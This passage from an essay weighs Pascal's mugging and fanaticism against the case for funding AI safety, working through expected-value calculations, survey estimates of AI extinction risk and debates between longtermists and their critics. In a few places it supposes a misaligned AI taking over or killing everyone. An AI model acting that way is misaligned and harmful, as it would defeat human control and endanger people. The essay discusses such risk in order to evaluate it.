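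Taking every trade is fanaticism, or "recklessness" as Beckstead and Thomas call it. If you refuse one, the devil can always raise the prize. To stop him for good, you must at some point hold that no prize, however large, would make up for a tiny cut in your chance of winning, which they call timidity. The only other way out is to reject the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. You could then say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

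This paradox doesn't assume that you maximise expected value, so if Masrani and Chugg want to rank gambles at all, they can't escape it just by giving up that rule. But it doesn't answer their complaint about invented probabilities, because the devil states his odds and you can rely on them.

Beckstead and Thomas don't recommend taking every trade either. To a fanatic, a tiny chance of enough happy years beats any sure good. The same chance of infinitely many years must be at least as attractive, so a fanatic should prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine our descendants being almost certain that infinite value is impossible. If these people were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything they had on looking for it instead of building a utopia, and carry on even as their hopes shrank. Masrani and Chugg are right that fanaticism is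 very hard to accept, but they haven't shown that any of the alternatives is easier to accept.

### Why the distant past might matter

Wilkinson thinks the alternatives are much harder to accept. His main argument starts from the assumption that the value of an outcome includes everything good and bad that has ever happened. Suppose you reject fanaticism, and hold that a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving *V* lives is no better than saving one life for certain, however large *V* is. (The argument works for much smaller probabilities, but 1 in 1,000 keeps the numbers readable.)

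You can't change what happened in the Indus Valley civilisation, a Bronze Age society that historians know little about. However good or bad its history was, adding that value to both of the options you are choosing between shouldn't change which one you prefer. Otherwise you would have to study ancient history before you could choose a charity.

Now suppose you don't know how good that history was. Pick any total value that the world might reach. Saving one life for certain makes the difference between reaching that total and missing it only if the world would otherwise fall short by no more than one life. The gamble makes the difference if the world would fall short by no more than *V* lives and you also win. So the gamble gives you a better chance of reaching the total if

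1/1,000 × P(short by up to *V* lives) > P(short by up to 1 life)

If your uncertainty is spread widely enough, and *V* is large enough, the gamble is more likely than the sure thing to reach every level of total value, so it stochastically dominates the sure thing. Wilkinson's example of suitable uncertainty is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails. In this case its scale, a measure of its width, would need to be at least 1,000 lives.

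You should therefore take the gamble while you are ignorant about the Indus Valley. Yet you know that if archaeologists discovered exactly how good its history was, you would stop thinking the gamble was better, whatever they found. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

Wilkinson's argument is clever, but it works only if your uncertainty has no worst case. If there is a worst value the past could have had, saving one life guarantees a total at least one life above it. The gamble doesn't guarantee that, so it can't dominate. The Indus Valley civilisation had a finite population and lasted about 2,000 years, which presumably limits how bad its history could have been. Wilkinson concedes that people may know enough about ancient Egypt, his other example, to avoid the problem there. He has a stronger case if the uncertainty concerns the whole universe. In January 2025, *Ethics*,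 which had published his paper, published an opposing one, Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism*.

### Three ways to set a limit

The philosopher Christian Tarsney says in 80,000 Hours' *Christian Tarsney on future bias and a possible solution to moral fanaticism* that he is attracted to a more permissive rule, the "weird and crazy" view that we only have to avoid options that another option stochastically dominates. Neither of Shivani's options dominates the other on lives saved alone, but nobody knows how many inhabited planets there are, or how well things are going on them. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that this uncertainty is great enough for many long shots to dominate safe options, at least when the chance of success is one in a billion or more, and probably at much lower chances. Tarsney's rule would then require us to take many long shots with high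 expected value, but leave the most extreme ones optional.

The drawback is that the rule excludes few options unless we are also uncertain about the rest of the universe, such as how many distant planets are inhabited. Compare saving one life for certain with a 99.9% chance of saving a million. Neither option dominates, so if nothing else in the universe were uncertain, the rule would let you save the one. It's odd that the number of inhabited planets should affect that choice.

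Another way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on value. Beckstead and Thomas show that maximising expected value leads to fanaticism exactly when there is no such limit. But suppose that 10 billion happy years would take your life extremely close to the limit, and compare two bets on a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 10¹⁰ happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Bet B | 10⁸⁰ happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

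You would have to choose A, because the extra happy years in B add so little that the extra second of misery outweighs them. A limit would also make the value of helping people today depend on events in distant galaxies. If enough good things had already happened there, the world would be so close to the limit that ending extreme poverty would hardly improve it.

You may also find it hard to keep to an upper limit on value if you aren't certain there is one. Suppose you are 99.9% confident in the limit and handle your remaining doubt by maximising expected value across theories with and without it. A large enough prize will then always outweigh your confidence, and you will still be a fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this could equally be a reason not to handle moral uncertainty that way.

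The oldest proposal is to treat very small probabilities as zero, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended. Monton's reason is that we only live once. Your average winnings would approach a gamble's expected value if you could repeat it enough times, but nobody lives long enough to do that with a one-in-a-trillion gamble. Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral decisions, so long shots would eventually succeed if everyone took them. This reply is more convincing for separate gambles than for existential risk. A million donors who try to prevent the same catastrophe don't get a million independent chances, because either it happens or it doesn't.

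Thresholds also have technical problems. Your chance of living ten more happy years may be well above the threshold while your chance of living them in any one exact way is below it, so whether you ignore the chance depends on how finely you describe the outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring the best and worst ends of the whole range of outcomes, except to break ties. But any threshold still gives strange results for chances close to it. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a chance just below 1 in 100,000 of saving 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above 1 in 100,000 of saving one.

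A threshold of one in a million might also rule out precautions that most people support. According to *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the chance that a planet-killing asteroid will hit Earth is between about one in a million and one in 10 million per century.

### Which side of the limit is existential-risk work on?

All three proposals are awkward, but so is fanaticism, and it's reasonable to think that expected value needs some limit. That doesn't settle whether existential-risk work exceeds the limit, but a dialogue by Balfour makes it seem likely that some of it does. In the dialogue, a stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint. The stranger hands him longtermist research that estimates the number of future people at around 10 quadrillion. He then says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that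 will wipe out humanity, and that the brewery also makes vaccines but needs another £2 for its electricity bill. The descendant gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, so the combined probability is one in a quadrillion and the pint saves ten lives in expectation. He objects that humanity is 99% likely to go extinct later anyway, but the pint would still save a tenth of a life in expectation, which is a lot for £2, so he pays.

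The mugger adds that Pascal will face the same problem for the rest of his life, because even his small choices might affect the future. If Pascal drives to the shop near a diplomatic building, he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal counters with a story in which the other shop's bright orange packaging puts a future leader in a rash mood. But the two stories are unlikely to have exactly the same probability, and even the smallest difference determines where he should shop.

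Balfour's mugger is harder to dismiss than Bostrom's because he doesn't need to claim magical powers. He can take the size of the prize from longtermists themselves. But his success still depends on a probability of one in a quadrillion. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for $1 billion of AI safety grants is one in 100,000, which is 10 billion times larger.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) rely on this difference. They note that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. They think society's chance of improving the far future is well above one in a million. They are less sure about individuals, and accept that the chances may be "problematically small" for someone giving $10,000. They put that donor's chance at one in 10 billion, although their example of a $10 billion programme implies one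 in 100 billion. They also describe research on non-fanatical decision theories as "embryonic", and say that nobody can yet settle the question with confidence.

Ignoring chances below some threshold causes trouble because a group's chance of doing good can be above the threshold while each member's is below it. If 100,000 people each give $10,000, they raise the $1 billion that Greaves and MacAskill had in mind. With a threshold of one in a million, each donor could ignore the good their own gift might do, even though their combined chance would be ten times the threshold.

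One way to avoid this is to apply the threshold to the probability of an outcome rather than the probability that a donor changes it. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of survival and $1 billion would raise it to 90.001%. Survival is likely with or without the money, so under Beckstead and Thomas's version of the threshold we could still count the improvement. The same threshold would exclude the magical reward that Bostrom's mugger promises, because that reward is wildly improbable. A critic can answer that donors are choosing what to do with their own money, which will make no difference 99,999 times in 100,000, but much the same objection would apply to voting.

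The expected size of the future also depends on a small probability. Tarsney finds in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that longtermism does well if we simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world its advantage depends heavily on minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs. For example, Greaves and MacAskill say that even a 0.01% credence that humanity will fill the Milky Way adds at least 10³² people to the expected total. The chance that spending $1 billion prevents a catastrophe and humanity then fills the Milky Way is 1/100,000 × 1/10,000, or one in a billion. If we ignored probabilities below one in a million, we would have to leave all those people out of the calculation.

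On Greaves and MacAskill's other figures, though, the case for AI safety doesn't need them. Suppose that if we avoid catastrophe, there is a 50% chance that humanity stays on Earth for a million years and 10¹⁴ people live. The combined probability is now one in 200,000, which is above the limit, and $1 billion saves 500 million lives in expectation, or $2 a life, compared with about $4,000 for bed nets. The philosopher Petra Kosonen likewise argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* that longtermism can survive if we discount small probabilities.

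Even if fanaticism is absurd, that shows only that we should stop maximising expected value when probabilities are extreme. To reject expected value for decisions about existential risk, Masrani and Chugg would also have to show that the probabilities in those decisions are extreme. A rule against maximising expected value when a donor's chance of making a difference is below one in a million would excuse Shivani from giving her $10,000 to AI safety. It wouldn't excuse a government with $1 billion to spend, unless the real chance of success is less than a tenth of what Greaves and MacAskill assumed.

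## Is work on AI risk a bet on a tiny probability?

Shivani's donation to AI safety involves three different probabilities:

- the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe
- the chance that her money prevents it
- the chance that the future would otherwise contain an enormous number of people

Most people who have estimated the chance of catastrophe don't think it is tiny. Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament on existential risks, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records on shorter-run questions). The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

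Some individuals have given higher figures more recently. In 2025 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton put the chance that AI takes over at 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". In 2026 Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, put his own estimate at 50% in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*. These three are well known partly because they worry about AI, so they don't represent experts in general. They also weren't all estimating the same thing.

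The highest of these numbers is about 130 times the lowest, and discussion hasn't narrowed the gap much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading each other.

Still, even 0.38% is about one in 260. Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, argues in *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* that worries about Pascal's mugging don't apply to probabilities of one in a million or more, because people routinely and prudently guard against such risks. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for engine failures in simulators and plan for one before every take-off. A pilot who skipped the planning would almost certainly land safely, but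 people don't regard the planning as a case of Pascal's mugging.

Shivani's $10,000 has a one in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, a probability that Lewis says seems "reasonably pascalian". But under his test, she could count the gift as part of the $1 billion programme, whose chance of one in 100,000 is above his threshold.

A commenter on Lewis's post thought the evidence for a probability matters more than its size. In their view, if good astronomical models gave a new asteroid-tracking programme a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction, we should take that number at face value. They called a probability Pascalian if somebody more or less made it up and it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. This is close to Masrani's complaint about Shivani's numbers. Lewis agreed that evidence matters but would rather shrink a poorly supported estimate, by orders of magnitude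 if necessary, and then use the result like any other number.

Critics can accept all this and still say that the tiny probability is the chance of an enormous future. Greaves and MacAskill's largest scenario has 10⁴⁵ future lives, most of them digital minds spread across the Milky Way. If that scenario dominates the calculation, a high risk from AI makes the argument slightly more like a mugging, because a species that is likely to destroy itself is less likely to fill a galaxy. Some defenders of AI safety work dislike the argument too. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that "some very silly people" have used Pascalian reasoning about the long-term future.

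### Counting only people alive today

The simplest way to find out how much depends on the enormous future is to leave it out. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.001%, Shivani's $10,000 cuts it by one in 10 billion. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, she saves

8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 0.8 lives

She could save about three people by buying bed nets. For the two donations to be equally good, $1 billion would have to cut the risk by about 0.0036%. Bed nets therefore do more good, but by less than a factor of four, and the estimate for AI safety could easily be wrong by more than that in either direction. Nets also mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, so the gap is wider when measured in years of life.

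But a project can be worse than bed nets and still be an excellent use of public money. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who argued with Masrani about dice, make this case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which doesn't rely on longtermism, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They also think democratic governments shouldn't use strong longtermism to set this spending, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

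Greaves and MacAskill estimate that a $1 billion programme would cut the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points. In expectation, that would save about 3,400 of the 340 million people in the United States. US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, which makes those lives worth about $34 billion. The programme therefore easily passes a cost-benefit test, even if we count only people now living in the United States.

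Pascal's mugging is a poor objection to this argument because the argument involves no vast reward. Masrani's complaint about invented numbers still applies, since the argument needs some estimate of what $1 billion would achieve. But even if that estimate were 30 times too high, the programme would still be worth its cost.

### "Tomorrow may not arrive"

Greaves and MacAskill assume that a benefit counts the same whenever it arrives. In his first essay, Masrani replied that the present should count for more, because "tomorrow may not arrive". But their assumption only rules out pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit merely because it comes later, so his reply isn't a reason to reject the assumption.

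Thornley explained the difference with an example. Suppose you think a bomb in a classroom will kill 30 children in a year's time, then learn that it will instead kill 30 children in ten years' time. It would be absurd to be less horrified. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that if we discounted by 1% a year, one death in 6,000 years' time would matter more than a billion deaths in 9,000 years' time. Chugg largely agreed, but he observed that we stipulate in such examples that the future people will exist, and in practice nobody knows that.

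Longtermists already allow for this by multiplying the value of future lives by the probability that humanity survives long enough for people to live them. That can change the answer enormously. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the total existential risk this century at one in six. Suppose that every later century is just as dangerous, that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, and that 10 billion people live in each century humanity survives. Humanity then has a 16% chance of lasting ten more centuries and a 1% chance of lasting 25. If we get through this century, the expected number of people in all later ones is

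10¹⁰ × (5/6 + (5/6)² + (5/6)³ + …) = 5 × 10¹⁰

Shivani's donation now saves about five future lives, as well as the 0.8 of a life among people alive today.

| Who counts | Lives saved by $10,000 for AI safety | Lives saved by $10,000 for nets |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 0.8 | about 3 |
| Future people, with a one-in-six risk every century | about 5 | about 3 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's quadrillion people | 100,000 | about 3 |

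Masrani's remark is therefore more damaging as a point about survival than as a point about time preference. It can reduce 100,000 lives to five without treating anyone's life as less important. (The nets figure leaves out any effect on later generations.)

The philosopher David Thorstad found a more general problem, which he set out in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Call the risk in each century *r* and the value of a century that we survive *v*. If we get through this century, it and all later centuries are together worth

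*v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*/*r*

An action that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises our chance of getting through by *f* × *r*. It is therefore worth *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, or *f* × *v*. The risk cancels out because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove but also shortens the future we can expect if we survive this century. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life, which is a great deal but not astronomical. People who think we are in great danger often treat the danger as a reason to think that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, which is a mistake in Thorstad's model.

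### How much is a 1% chance worth?

Longtermists can escape this result if what they call the time of perils hypothesis is true, meaning that existential risk is high now but will become very low if we survive the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and one in 60,000 in each century after that. Humanity can then expect to last about 60,000 more centuries, with 600 trillion people living in them, and Shivani's $10,000 saves 60,000 lives.

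The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable. Even if it has only a 1% chance of being true, Shivani saves 600 lives in expectation, 200 times as many as with nets. He criticises Thorstad for calling the arguments for the hypothesis "inconclusive", as if that were enough to set it aside.

Thornley had made a similar argument against Masrani. He thought people who deny longtermism have to be overconfident. For example, they have to be almost certain that capable people with billions of pounds couldn't reduce the risk of extinction by even 0.00001%.

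Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics*, calls this kind of reply the "nontrivial probability gambit". Someone gives an implausible claim a probability of, say, 1%, without offering much new evidence for it, and points out that 1% is enough for their argument to work. His parody is the "time of carols", a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would give that a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There are countless detailed stories about the far future, and at most one of any competing set can be true, so most must be very improbable. He thinks anyone who treats a particular story as an exception needs an argument for doing so.

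The versions of the time of perils that produce very high values combine several claims. Thorstad lists four: that risk is startlingly high today, that it will fall within a few centuries, that the drop will be by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and that risk will then stay low for something like a million or a billion years. If you give each claim a 30% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the probability that all four are true is 0.8%, and this adds almost 500 lives to the value of Shivani's donation. If you give each claim 5%, the probability is one in 160,000, and this adds less than half a life. Neither set of estimates is obviously unreasonable, but only the first makes her donation far better than nets.

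Thorstad also warns that expected value shrinks quickly if longtermists use the gambit repeatedly. Suppose that Shivani's donation saves 100,000 lives only if three independent claims are true, such as one about future risk, one about population and one about ethics, and that each has a 1% chance of being true. The chance that all three are true is one in a million, so her donation saves a tenth of a life in expectation.

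Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that he had used 1% to explain how expected value works, not to persuade anyone who thinks the right figure is negligible. He also thought the time of perils far more credible than the time of carols. He is right that showing a hypothesis to be "probably false" doesn't defeat an argument that needs only a small chance that it is true, though Thorstad is right that somebody has to defend that small chance. Thornley's charge of overconfidence is much stronger against people who dismiss broad claims, such as that humanity will one day settle other planets, than against people who doubt a long chain of specific ones.

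### Can anyone predict what AI will do?

Masrani doesn't think longtermists can defend their estimates even of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Masrani (2021), in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, relies on an argument by the philosopher Karl Popper:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
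3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.

The second step is the important one. If you could work out today what scientists will discover tomorrow, you would already know it today. Popper said his argument doesn't rule out every social prediction, and he allowed predictions that certain developments will happen under certain conditions.

Max Daniel, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, answered that longtermists need only predictions of that kind. He compared AI with climate change, where governments make policy even though nobody can predict which batteries or methods of carbon capture people will invent by 2100. He thought AI might be harder to forecast, but only by degree. He added that an accurate forecast of warming in 2100 isn't much use if a misaligned AI kills everyone in 2050.

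Masrani insists that climate forecasts differ in kind from AI forecasts because they use physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while AI forecasts use trends, which can stop at any time. An astronomer can say that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because gravity won't change before then. But if a child is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two, it doesn't follow that she will be fifty feet tall at fifty. He thinks people who extrapolate from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, make the same mistake.

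The distinction between laws and trends is sound, but climate forecasts need both. We can use physics to estimate roughly how much warming a given quantity of greenhouse gas will cause, but not how much gas people will emit in 2080. Masrani partly concedes this in an appendix, where he follows the forecaster Nate Silver in doubting climate predictions eighty or a hundred years ahead. AI forecasts deserve less trust because forecasters have no equivalent of the greenhouse effect to start from, but Daniel's comparison still holds.

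Popper's argument also proves less about AI than Masrani needs it to. In the forum discussion, Masrani distinguished between predicting that we will have some piece of knowledge and predicting what it will be. You can reasonably say that physicists will one day unify quantum mechanics and general relativity without knowing how. Likewise, you can predict that somebody will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, without knowing how.

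Yet in the same 2021 essay Masrani gave "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a "completely nonsensical" prediction. AI progress since then has undermined that remark. Five years later, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. By July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. People disagree about what counts as AGI, but it makes sense to ask whether it will exist by 2071. Anyone who extrapolated the trend in AI progress in 2021 was closer to the truth than anyone who refused to.

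These achievements remove one reason for giving a very low estimate of the risk, the belief that highly capable AI is too remote to think about. They don't show that AI will cause a catastrophe, since a system can prove theorems without having dangerous goals or the means to act on them. The estimate still depends on whether people will be able to control such systems. Popper's argument is a bigger problem for claims about the size of the future than for forecasts about AI, because a forecast about AI in 2050 extends a trend by a few decades, whereas Greaves and MacAskill's Milky Way scenarios last for 100 billion centuries.

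### What the hosts have said since

In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Shapira responded in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) that Kapoor and Narayanan had misunderstood the basics of Bayesian epistemology. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) That November he debated the same question with Masrani and Chugg, including whether it makes sense to put numbers on all one's beliefs. According to Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful* (2024), Shapira took the Bayesian side and the hosts took Popper's, and they left superintelligence and AI doom for a planned second part.

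Chugg and Masrani's show notes for *Is P(doom) meaningful* link to a post about forecasts that lose their calibration more than a year ahead. Calibrated forecasters are right about 70% of the time when they say 70%. If that skill fades within a year or so, it gives little support to anyone's estimate for 2100. The notes also give the superforecasters' estimate of doom as about 1%. But the loss of calibration weakens low estimates as much as high ones, so the hosts can't use that figure as evidence that the risk is small.

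In August 2025 the hosts of *Increments*, Chugg and Masrani, responded to a video by 80,000 Hours about superintelligence. They write in their notes that they "push back against the AGI hype". They discussed the pitfalls of reasoning from trends, as Masrani had in 2021, and asked whether developers were running out of good training data, citing an estimate in the notes that the data would run out in 2027 or 2028. This is a better argument than calling a prediction nonsensical, because it gives a reason a particular trend might stop and a date by which to check, though the trend had not stopped by December 2026.

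A month later they discussed, among other things, whether Bayesian reasoning is responsible for fears of AI doom with Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The hosts also argued with the journalist Robert Wright about his book on AI, in an episode that appears as Wright's *AI, Evolution, and The God Test*. In January 2026 Chugg and Masrani returned to effective altruism after two years away and asked whether the movement had been a front for AI safety from the beginning. The episode's notes quote an old forum post that recommends talking about "lives saved" in public and letting committed members hear about existential risk. If the movement's founders hid their priorities, that would be a good reason to distrust them, but it wouldn't make an AI catastrophe any less likely.
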